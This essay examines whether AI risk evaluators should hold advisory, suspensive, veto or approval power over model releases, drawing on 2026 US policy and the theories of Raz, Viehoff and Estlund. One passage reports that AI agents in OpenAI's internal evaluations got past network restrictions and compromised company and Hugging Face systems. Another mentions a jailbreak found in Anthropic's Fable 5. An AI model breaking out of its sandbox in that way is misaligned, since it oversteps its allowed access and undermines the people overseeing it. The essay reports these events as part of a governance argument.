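# Should Expertise in Evaluating AI Risk Confer Authority to Approve or Block Deployments?

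## What a deployment decision is and who makes it now

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments and independent organisations also run tests, usually with the company's permission. In this field, an evaluator is any person or body that tests a model, or a developer's safeguards, for severe risks. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the developer's own company. Evaluators may know better than anyone else what a new model could do in the wrong hands, but people who work on AI governance disagree about whether this knowledge entitles evaluators to approve or block a deployment, or only to be heard before someone else decides.

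### Three tasks in one release

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and plans to launch it on Monday. An evaluator who has spent three weeks testing the model estimates a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that someone will use it within a year of release to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The developer has read the evaluator's report and thinks the figure is too high. It wants to launch anyway because hospitals are waiting for the model and a rival will have something similar by spring. Both write to a government official, who has until Monday to answer.

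The evaluator has already done part of this by estimating the risk at 1 in 1,000. That figure is a factual estimate, though a shaky one. It rests on what the model did in tests, how well the safeguards held, and guesses about how many people would try to misuse the model and how skilled they are. A second evaluator might study the same material and arrive at 1 in 10,000. More testing, or better data on attackers, could in principle bring the two estimates together.

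Deciding whether a risk is acceptable means judging whether the benefits of release justify it, and officials who accept the same risk estimate can disagree about that. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is ten deaths. An official who counts only expected deaths will approve the release if the model saves more than ten lives through better medicine. An official who regards one disaster with 10,000 dead as far worse than 10,000 separate deaths may refuse, as may one who objects that the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

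Someone then has to decide whether to launch the model, and that decision has to bind even the people who think it is mistaken.

One body could do all three tasks, or three bodies could do one each. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and they observe that different parties hold these with no structure to connect them. Their division doesn't make clear who should do the second task, deciding how much risk is too much, because the builder, the checker and whoever has the authority to stop could each claim it. Much of the dispute over evaluators' authority is about this task, while hardly anyone denies that evaluators should estimate the risk.

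### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

"Giving evaluators a say" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Power | What its holder may do | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Be consulted or heard, with no binding effect | The official must hear the evaluator, and may then ignore her |
| Referral | Oblige another body to consider stopping the release | The evaluator sends the case to a safety board, which has to take it up; the launch goes ahead unless the board acts |
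| Suspensive | Stop the release for a limited time while another body decides | The evaluator holds the launch for 30 days, and the board rules within them |
| Veto, or blocking power | Stop a release that others want, without being able to order one | The evaluator says no, and the launch is off |
| Approval | Permit a release that is forbidden until permission comes | Nothing launches until the evaluator says yes |

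The ranking covers formal powers, which don't always match influence. An adviser who can publish can do a developer more damage than one bound by a nondisclosure agreement. A 30-day suspension is close to a veto for a company whose rival is three weeks behind, but only a nuisance for one with a year's lead.

The holder of either a veto or an approval power can keep a model off the market. A veto ranks lower because its holder has to act to stop a release, while the holder of an approval power can stop one by doing nothing. This difference matters when the evaluator fails to finish an evaluation. If the evaluator had unlimited time and staff, a model would be released under either power exactly when both the developer and the evaluator wanted it to be.

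The size of the gap is easy to work out. Suppose developers submit a batch of models, the evaluator fails to reach a conclusion on a share *q* of them, and it would clear a share *c* of those that it does finish. With an approval power, the share released is (1 − *q*)*c*. With a veto it is (1 − *q*)*c* + *q*, because every unfinished case goes out as well. The difference is exactly *q*. If the evaluator leaves 40% of cases unfinished and clears 80% of the rest, 48% of the models go out under an approval power and 88% under a veto, with the same staff making the same judgements. (This assumes that the evaluator is equally strict under both rules, which may not hold: a body that can stop things by sitting still has less reason to hurry.)

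Much therefore depends on the default rule, which determines what happens to a release if the reviewer does not finish in time. A legislature can require the reviewer's approval but let the developer launch anyway after a deadline. In cases the reviewer does not finish by then, the approval power works as a veto, because the release goes ahead unless the reviewer has blocked it.

The source of a power matters too. Parliament or Congress can confer one by law. A developer can also sign a contract that lets an outsider stop a deployment, a step that Rosenbacke and colleagues place between voluntary publication and legislation. Or it can give its own safety team a veto under company policy, but it can usually revoke that veto the same way, perhaps just when the team needs to use it.

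### Legitimacy and being right

Legitimacy is what makes a decision-maker's decisions rightfully binding on people who disagree with them. It is different from being right or merely having the legal power to decide.

Suppose the official approves the launch after a fair hearing, under a law that gives him the decision, and the disaster happens. His decision may have been a mistake or a reasonable bet that went badly, but he had the authority to make it, and the evaluator had reason to respect it at the time even though she disagreed. Now suppose instead that the evaluator loses the argument and disables the developer's servers on launch day. She may be right about the risk, and may even have prevented the disaster, but the developer had no duty to treat her judgement as final, because nobody had given her the decision and she is accountable to nobody for it.

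The two ideas are partly connected. A body that is wrong often enough will struggle to explain why anyone should keep obeying it, and some philosophers hold that a record of good decisions is part of what makes an authority legitimate. But the claim that someone should decide because she knows best still needs an argument, and so does the developer's claim to decide. The law gives a company the power to launch a model, but that does not show that the company is entitled to impose a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster on strangers.

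### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, the developer decides whether to deploy. President Trump set the current terms on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things in consultation with other offices.

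One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

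The order's 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, so it doesn't cover use inside the company. The benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't help if the disaster in the imagined case were an engineered disease. The order also has no provision for what happens if the NSA finds something alarming during the 30 days. On the scale above, the order creates slightly less than an advisory power, since an adviser has a right to be heard, while the government here sees a model only if the developer offers it.

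Under section 3(c), nobody may read that part of the order as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Tech Policy Press reads the clause as explicitly forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier spoken of, named after the agency that must approve drugs before sale, but the wording is a little narrower. It withholds authority only under that section of the order, so Congress could still create a licence, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under other laws. Those powers can be considerable. Also in June, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models effectively off the market, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Developers are therefore normally free to launch, but officials have shown that they can override that freedom with tools that Congress designed for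 other purposes.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service (2026) warned that the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model because major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the problem. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu was concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch an error. She proposed that federally funded research centres assess models independently, but that government agencies still make the final decision to authorise them.

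It is unclear how the scheme works in practice because the White House has not made the framework public. Officials said they had completed it by the 1 August deadline but, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments of a model's offensive hacking ability before wider release. On 4 August officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but Forlini could not establish whether the text was final. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. Developers may know what the government will test for, but the people who would bear the risk and most evaluators outside government can't check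 whether the tests are any good.

A second channel runs through the Commerce Department's testing unit, previously known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The unit's own page now gives its name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows a 29 September order in which Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In May the unit signed agreements that allow it to evaluate models before public release and after deployment, Axios reports in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements are voluntary for developers. They give the unit access and a chance to comment, but developers still decide when to launch.

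The situation was essentially the same in late autumn. On 17 November, MeriTalk reported, Representative Josh Gottheimer was still arguing that voluntary testing could not substitute for national security oversight. The bill he had introduced a week earlier was in committee. It would require NSA review but generally let a developer launch if the government missed its deadline.

### The White House Accord

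On 29 September, the same day as the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. It has four layers, according to *US AI accord* in Business Standard. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the problems are fixed.

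The third layer is new in giving outside evaluators a formal role at six of the industry's largest firms. They inspect controls, but in Business Standard's account no layer gives the auditor a say in whether a model ships. The company picks the auditor, since the Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed one, and there is no single testing method that would let outsiders compare companies' audits. If the auditor in the imagined case found the safeguards inadequate, she would tell the board committee, which would decide what to do about Monday.

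Little of this was in place when the signatories met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date. Arnold & Porter point out that the Accord could still gain some force, because voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed. Those expectations might matter in a lawsuit after a disaster, but they give nobody a means of stopping the launch beforehand.

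The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in the autumn under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, represented the administration at the December meeting. ExecutiveGov, in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, describes the task force's job as coordinating federal efforts. When it began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Officials receive an incident report after something has gone wrong, so requiring one gives them no power over the release that led to the incident.

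### Outside evaluators and the British institute

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop." The most generous offer of access so far came in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators with that access will probably estimate risks better, and see them earlier, than those who get three weeks with a finished model. Seeing risks earlier matters because some of the trouble comes before any release. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count the ability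 to warn, audit or publish as control, so by their standard even evaluators with permanent access will have no control.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to restrict a model, but Britain has no equivalent. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can test frontier models before and after release when developers grant it access, advise ministers on its findings and publish results. It cannot delay or forbid a release, or compel a developer to hand over a model. When the government founded it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, ministers said it would not be a regulator.

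## The case for giving evaluators power to block a release

The strongest argument for letting evaluators stop a release goes like this:

1. Evaluators judge a model's severe risks more reliably than the people who would otherwise decide on its release.
2. Those people, the developers and politicians, face pressure to release.
3. Some of the possible harms cannot be reversed.
4. Developers and politicians can ignore advice.
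5. When people would do what they ought to do more reliably by obeying someone than by relying on their own judgement, that person has authority over them in the matter.
6. Evaluators should therefore be able to stop a release.

The fifth line connects knowledge to authority. Without it, the first four could all be true and evaluators might still deserve only to have their advice considered carefully.

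### How strong the factual premises are

Giving evaluators the power to block a release works if they predict disasters better than whoever would decide in their place, even if they don't predict them well. They will usually do better than a minister. It is harder to do better than the developer, whose engineers have worked on the model for months, while an outside evaluator may have had three weeks. But the evaluator has no financial stake in the launch and may know more about attackers. Government evaluators can draw on classified intelligence. For that reason, Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, wants the intelligence agencies consulted in any review.

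In the imagined case, developers are under pressure because a rival will have a similar model by spring. The pressure on politicians is less straightforward. According to Sexton, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June after another company found a jailbreak (a way around the model's guardrails) and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet the government responded to it very differently, and he asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after a dispute over military matters. If so, politicians sometimes block a model for reasons that have little to do with danger. That still supports taking the decision away from them, although a veto would only let evaluators stop a launch that politicians wrongly favour, not reverse a ban on a safe model.

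Irreversibility makes waiting valuable. Suppose the model would save 12 lives a year through better medicine. Launching on Monday then looks slightly worthwhile, since the expected toll is ten deaths. But suppose the evaluator's 1 in 1,000 estimate combines a 90% chance that the model is harmless with a 10% chance that it carries a 1 in 100 risk of the disaster. If one more month of testing would reveal which is true, waiting would raise the expected gain over the year from 2 lives to 9.9, because there would be a 90% chance of 11 months' benefit and no launch otherwise. If the model turns out to be harmless, one person will have died during the delay whom it would have saved.

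The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. A developer can't undo an epidemic, and it can't withdraw the model if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then copy). If switching the model off at the first sign of trouble could undo the harm, the developer could launch and learn at the same time, and waiting would achieve little. The example also assumes that the extra month settles the question. If the evaluator learned nothing in that time, patients would have waited without any benefit. Irreversibility alone therefore supports stopping a release while there is something left to learn, but not a permanent veto.

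The case for giving evaluators power to block a release depends on developers and politicians doing worse when they weigh an evaluator's advice than they would by simply following it. Showing that they can ignore the advice is not enough, because sometimes they are right to, as they would be if the evaluator put a risk at 1 in 1,000 when it should have been 1 in 10,000.

### From knowing better to being obeyed

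The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential theory, the service conception, on which authority is a service to the people who obey it. On this view, an authority is legitimate when people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by trying to follow those reasons directly. People weigh advice along with everything else, but someone who accepts an authority lets its order replace his own weighing. Raz calls such an order a pre-emptive reason.

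If racing a rival leads a developer's executives to underrate danger, they will probably underrate an evaluator's warning too, so the developer might need orders rather than advice. The executives would do better to agree in advance to stop a release whenever the evaluator rejects it.

The philosopher Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adapts Raz's idea to experts. On this account, a person is an expert for someone else on a subject if her judgements about it are more reliable than his. He has reason to do what morality requires, and so to take permissible steps that make him more likely to do it. Following her orders in place of his own judgement is one such step, so her orders bind him, including in at least some cases where she is mistaken. Viehoff finds no other plausible argument that expertise creates a duty to obey. He can't see why respecting experts should require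 obeying them, rather than listening carefully to them or giving them awards.

This theory can apply to a company even though the company's own reasons are largely commercial, because the reasons that count include moral requirements, such as respecting other people's rights. A developer has a duty not to expose strangers to unjustified danger, whether or not that suits it. The evaluator helps the developer do this duty, which benefits the strangers. Viehoff also allows authority to make up for failings other than ignorance, so the theory can cover executives who see the risk clearly and would launch anyway.

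### Viehoff's objection to rule by experts

Viehoff sets out this argument to show that two conditions prevent it from justifying epistocracy, David Estlund's word for rule by those who know best. Estlund's own objection to epistocracy is that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

The first condition is identifiability. The expert's orders are supposed to make up for a person's poor judgement, so he must be able to identify the expert and her orders more reliably than he could judge the original question. Suppose he would get the question right 70% of the time by himself, while the expert would get it right 90% of the time. If following the wrong person always gives him the wrong answer, he must pick out the expert more than about 78% of the time (0.70 ÷ 0.90) to do better by obeying than by judging for himself.

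The second is convergence. To rule a country, an expert must have authority over most of its people, so most of them must be able to identify the same expert.

Viehoff doubts that citizens can meet both conditions, because laws settle what people must do all things considered, and settling that takes moral expertise. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but he can check someone's record on moral questions only against his own moral views. People who disagree about morality will therefore find different experts. General qualities such as lack of bias are easier to spot, but too many people have them for everyone to settle on one person.

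A society could instead obey the holders of some visible title that happens to go with expertise. Viehoff expects this to go wrong over time, because a title that brings power and money attracts people who acquire it without the expertise, and citizens who never knew why the title mattered won't know when to stop obeying it.

### Does a narrow veto escape the objection?

An evaluator's veto is much narrower than rule over a country, since it only bars a few companies from releasing certain models. Viehoff accepts that experts could have similarly limited authority, over some people on some issues, and gives the example of a government's chief scientist. If citizens already have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the risk of spreading disease, and obeying the chief scientist is the best way to fulfil it, her directives may bind them.

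The example carries over to AI if a legislature sets the acceptable risk first. Suppose Congress forbade any release with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The evaluator in the imagined case would be making a factual claim when she said that the model exceeded the limit, and the developer could defer to her without sharing her moral views. If Congress told her only to stop "unacceptable" risks, she would have to weigh patients who need treatment against the possible victims of a disaster. People who disagree about how to do that will also disagree about who is an expert in it. Viehoff's objection therefore applies to an evaluator's veto unless someone else sets the threshold, even if the veto binds only a few companies.

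Companies can identify a good evaluator more easily than citizens can identify a moral expert, though it isn't easy. A developer's staff can rerun a test or check whether a reported jailbreak works, but they can't check estimates of rare disasters against what happens after release. If every model carried a 1 in 1,000 risk, a hundred releases would pass without disaster about 90% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, they would do so about 99% of the time. A clean record would therefore barely help a developer choose between evaluators who disagreed by a factor of ten. Viehoff also warns that a determined enough opponent can make even scientific expertise hard to recognise. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can pay for another's.

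The companies also need to defer to the same evaluator. Viehoff notes that where coordination matters enough, experts who can't coordinate many people will often lack authority even over those who recognise them as experts. A developer that holds its model back while a rival launches an equivalent one may prevent very little harm.

A statute can deal with much of this by naming one evaluator for everyone. Companies then know whom to obey, and Congress can replace an agency that has lost its competence, which reduces the danger of an evaluator having authority without expertise. But companies would have a duty to obey because the law had created the office, and a less expert successor would hold the same power. Viehoff argues that expertise gives voters and institutional designers some reason to put experts into offices of authority, but doesn't entitle experts to hold them. The case for a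 veto is more defensible if it treats evaluators' knowledge as a reason for others to give them that power, and drops the claim that they may block releases simply because they know best.

### Approval before release

Some supporters of a blocking power cite the precedent of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, which American law generally bars from use or sale until a regulator approves them. The applicant supplies evidence of safety, the regulator's technical staff examine it, and the regulator approves, refuses or asks for more evidence. Approval regulation would treat frontier AI (the most capable models) the same way.

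This is more power than the numbered argument supports, because evaluators' superior judgement is a reason to stop a model they have judged dangerous, but not one they have not yet judged. Supporters can reply that whoever creates a possibly irreversible risk should have to show that it is acceptable.

Some precedents help the case more than others. Drug reviewers can look at what happened to patients in a trial, while AI evaluators have to infer from tests what strangers might do with a model. Sexton compares AI with medicines, nuclear energy and cars, but American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards with tests and recalls. The technical staff who review aircraft, drugs or nuclear plants also don't formally have the last word, which belongs to agencies whose leaders the President appoints.

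Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed something close to the full model. Her National AI Charter Act would require developers of high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new federal authority would manage the testing, so independent evaluators would gain no power of their own. Jayapal has published the plan as a framework but has not introduced it as a bill.

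### Third Way's mandatory vetting

In his August memo, Sexton calls for a mandatory, independent evaluation of whether each new frontier model is safe to release. A developer could not release a model that failed. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and evaluations would continue after release. He would also raise the budget of CAISI, as the Commerce Department's testing unit was then called, from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

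Sexton offers two ways to run the vetting. In the first, CAISI itself would decide whether a model was safe. It could easily use classified information, but he worries that the White House could interfere and that CAISI would be slow, since companies release models every few months and agencies such as the FDA can take years. In the second, the government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). They could put some distance between the decision and the White House, but the developers would be paying them, and badly designed rules could turn them into rubber stamps.

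Sexton proposes a compulsory review that a model must pass. This amounts to an approval power, which is hard to reconcile with his denial that he wants to give the government "a standing veto", something he says it already has in practice. He would require any decision to block a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. He doesn't say what happens to a model if the reviewers run late, or how much risk is too much. Unless Congress set the acceptable level of risk, the reviewers would have to set it themselves, and their claim to authority is weakest on that question.

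The IVO bills in Congress give evaluators less power than Sexton wants. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton complains that neither this bill nor the related draft Great American AI Act requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

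### The American AI Security Act

A bill that Josh Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require a review before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30.

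Developers would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deploying. This gives the agency a veto if it may recommend against release, but if it may only recommend fixes, a developer that makes them can launch. The evaluator in the imagined case might ask for stronger safeguards on biology questions, see the developer add them, and still think the remaining risk too high.

Under the bill's default rule, a model can be released if its review is late. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversibility, because the models released unreviewed may include those that were hardest to assess. An understaffed NSA would lose its power over more models as its backlog grew.

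This fits Gottheimer's stated purpose. When he announced the bill in September, he said, "This isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He also told MeriTalk and others at a November event that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Independent evaluators would therefore gain no blocking power. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. An NSA specialist who found a danger would still need her superiors to turn her finding into a recommendation.

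The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 votes in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump remains in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

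Several rival plans would also create a power to stop models, but would give it to the government. Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026). The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

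## The case for leaving the decision with accountable officials

Most American plans for stopping dangerous models would have a government official make the final decision after hearing from evaluators. The main argument for this arrangement is the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, though he was not writing about AI. If he is right, evaluators could judge risks better than anyone in government and still not be entitled to make the decision.

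### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund's target is an argument with three steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. The people who know better may therefore rule the rest.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some decisions are better than others, as does anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust. He also accepts that some people are better judges of those decisions, since nearly everyone thinks that some people are much worse. But he denies that this gives the better judges a right to rule. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online magazine, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy.

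Estlund argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so patients' deference to doctors doesn't show that expertise alone confers authority. Most people have never consented to their government, so in politics expertise would have to confer authority by itself. The same is true of a model release, because neither the strangers at risk nor the patients waiting for the model have agreed to let the evaluator decide for them.

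Estlund rejects the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the rules, which someone might add to repair the argument. Under that principle, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to be convinced. He finds the result no better with economists in place of Catholics, and it would be no better with AI evaluators. Raz and Viehoff offer a more careful link between knowledge and authority, but Viehoff agrees with Estlund that it won't support rule by experts over a whole country.

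### Acceptable to all qualified points of view

Estlund proposes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He rejects the simpler rule that a justification must be acceptable to everybody, because a Nazi's objection could then defeat an otherwise sound argument for equal rights. So he sets aside objections that depend on crazy or vicious views, and leaves open what else might disqualify a view.

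Estlund argues that a reasonable objection to someone's authority can count even if it is mistaken. Even if the Pope had a direct line to God, he says, it wouldn't follow that governments could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can be mistaken without being crazy or vicious. Likewise, even when an expert is right and is the best judge available, she has authority only if reasonable people could not reject her claim to be the best judge.

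Estlund doubts that any ranking of citizens by political wisdom could be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. Caplan's research compared economists with the public and controlled for traits such as race and gender. Estlund answers that some other trait, which nobody has yet thought to control for, might be more common among graduates and distort their judgement more than their education improves it. He does not claim that such a trait exists. His objection requires only that a reasonable citizen could worry that it does.

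Reasonable people could have similar worries about AI evaluators. A patient might suspect that people who spend their careers imagining disasters give disasters too much weight. Someone else might suspect evaluators of going easy on the industry, because governments have to hire many skilled evaluators from the companies they will test. These suspicions matter much less when an evaluator's claim is narrow enough that people who distrust her can rerun the test.

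A poll showing that most people trust evaluators would not meet Estlund's test, because a reasonable minority might still object.

Officials need a justification too, and Estlund doesn't think fairness alone can provide one. Tossing a coin between two policies is perfectly fair, but nobody would feel bound by the result as they do by a law. He concludes that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to produce good decisions, or at least better ones than a coin would. Other procedures may be more accurate, but democracy is the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view can accept. He calls this theory epistemic proceduralism.

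His model is a jury trial. A jailer may not free a prisoner because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, and a vigilante may not punish someone whom the jury acquitted. The verdict binds both of them, within limits, even when it is wrong. It would not bind them if juries picked verdicts at random.

Estlund argues that a procedure binds people who never agreed to it because it would have been wrong for them to refuse, and a wrongful refusal of authority binds them just as consent would have. This is the most contestable part of the theory. He accepts that wrongful refusal does not always have this effect. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses for bad reasons.

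On Estlund's account, evaluators are like expert witnesses, who may know more than anyone on the jury but don't get a vote. His argument also supports a duty to consult them. If an official's authority rests partly on a procedure that tends to get things right, he weakens that authority each time he decides without hearing from the people who tested the model.

### Replies from Caplan, Lippert-Rasmussen and Mulligan

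Caplan replies in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists stops voters from imposing a tariff, it mainly prevents the majority from bossing consumers around. He also argues that if it is arrogant to give orders because you know better, it is even more arrogant to give them when you don't.

An evaluator's veto resembles Caplan's panel, since it only stops a developer from imposing a risk on strangers. That makes it easier to defend than a general power to govern. But a veto also imposes a loss on the patients the deployment would have helped, so somebody still has to justify it. Caplan shows that majorities need a justification for their power, which Estlund never denied, but Caplan doesn't supply one for experts.

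Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that Estlund did not consider the full range of epistocratic views and that some arguments for them survive his objections. The argument for a narrow technical veto looks like a good candidate, because reasonable people have less room to dispute who is good at breaking safeguards than who is politically wise.

Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless has his own reason to doubt that greater expertise always justifies greater authority. Different procedures can offer different options, and a mediocre choice among good options may turn out better than the best choice among poor ones. Suppose, in the imagined case, that the model would save 12 lives over the year but cause ten expected deaths. An evaluator who can only clear or block it, and who always chooses correctly, will clear it, for an expected gain of two lives. An official might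 also be able to restrict the model to hospitals. Suppose this would save eight lives and cause one expected death. If he chose this option only half the time and blocked the model otherwise, he would be a worse judge than the evaluator, but the expected gain would be 3.5 lives.

This argument depends on whether officials or evaluators have the better options, and a legislature can change that. Congress could let evaluators order a restricted release, or leave an official with only a crude ban.

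In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Thomas Mulligan argues against the acceptability requirement itself. He proposes that an objection to one form of government is unsound if it would also rule out every other plausible form. He then argues that Estlund's objection to educated rulers also applies to voters.

Many moderately good judges can outperform one excellent judge, which may give democracy an advantage. If each voter independently has a 52% chance of being right, a majority vote among more than 2,633 of them beats a despot who is right 98% of the time. But a reasonable person could believe that shared biases cancel this advantage. Mulligan cites Caplan's finding that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, as well as studies suggesting that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008. So if reasonable doubt is enough to rule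 out government by the educated, it also rules out government by the majority.

Estlund anticipated something like this. He holds that unequal voting needs extra justification because, unlike majority rule, it formally and permanently places some people under others. Mulligan answers that Americans already live under unelected officials. Executive agencies write rules backed by criminal law, and they must accept public comments but needn't follow them.

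Mulligan makes one convincing objection to Estlund, who would let people reject epistocracy because of biases that nobody can describe or test. Hardly any institution could withstand objections of that kind. Mulligan would count an objection as reasonable only if there is some evidence for it. People could then object to evaluators over the conflict of interest when a developer pays its own auditor, but not over a bare suspicion that safety researchers are odd.

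But his argument doesn't remove the original fallacy. Even if democracy is hard to justify, it doesn't follow that experts may rule, and Mulligan says he has not proved that epistocracy can be justified. His point about agencies may be a harder problem for defenders of accountable officials. Nobody elects the Commerce Secretary, so if his authority depends on accountability to the public, it depends on how much control voters and their representatives actually have over him.

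### When a legislature confers the power

If Congress passed a law giving evaluators a veto, the answer to Estlund's question would be that the law made the evaluator in the imagined case boss for this one purpose. Estlund can accept this, since he says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* that there can be legitimate bosses and that he rejects only "because I know best" as the reason. Her expertise would explain only why Congress chose her, which is also the role Viehoff gives it. The fallacy is therefore an objection to an evaluator who claims a veto without such a law, but not to a statutory veto.

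A contract is a less complete answer. A developer that agrees to let an outsider block its releases can't complain when the outsider does so, but the patients who lose access to the model never agreed to that arrangement.

It is harder to say whether a legislature should also let evaluators decide how much risk is too much. Estlund prescribes almost no institutions, so his framework doesn't settle this. Defenders of official control have to argue that evaluators would make that choice less well, or would answer to too few people for it. An official has a superior who can dismiss him, and legislators can question him about the patients as well as the possible victims. A law that protected evaluators from dismissal would make them harder to correct as well as harder to bully.

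### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a federal law that would guarantee evaluators a role but give them no power to stop a release. Khan (2026) goes through the plan provision by provision in a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess what a model could do, how well its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. It could recommend changes, but not approve or block a deployment. The developer would decide whether to deploy, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, with no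 blanket exemption for those that had followed the rules.

In the imagined case, if the evaluator finished on time and found the risk too high, the developer could publish her finding alongside its own reply and still launch on Monday. If she was late, the developer could launch without waiting for her finding.

OpenAI writes that representative government, not private companies alone, should decide how society manages frontier risks. But the blueprint has officials set the general rules and leaves each release decision to the developer. It therefore agrees with the part of Estlund's argument that denies power to experts, but it doesn't give that power to accountable officials instead. Under the blueprint, neither an official nor an evaluator could overrule the developer on a particular launch.

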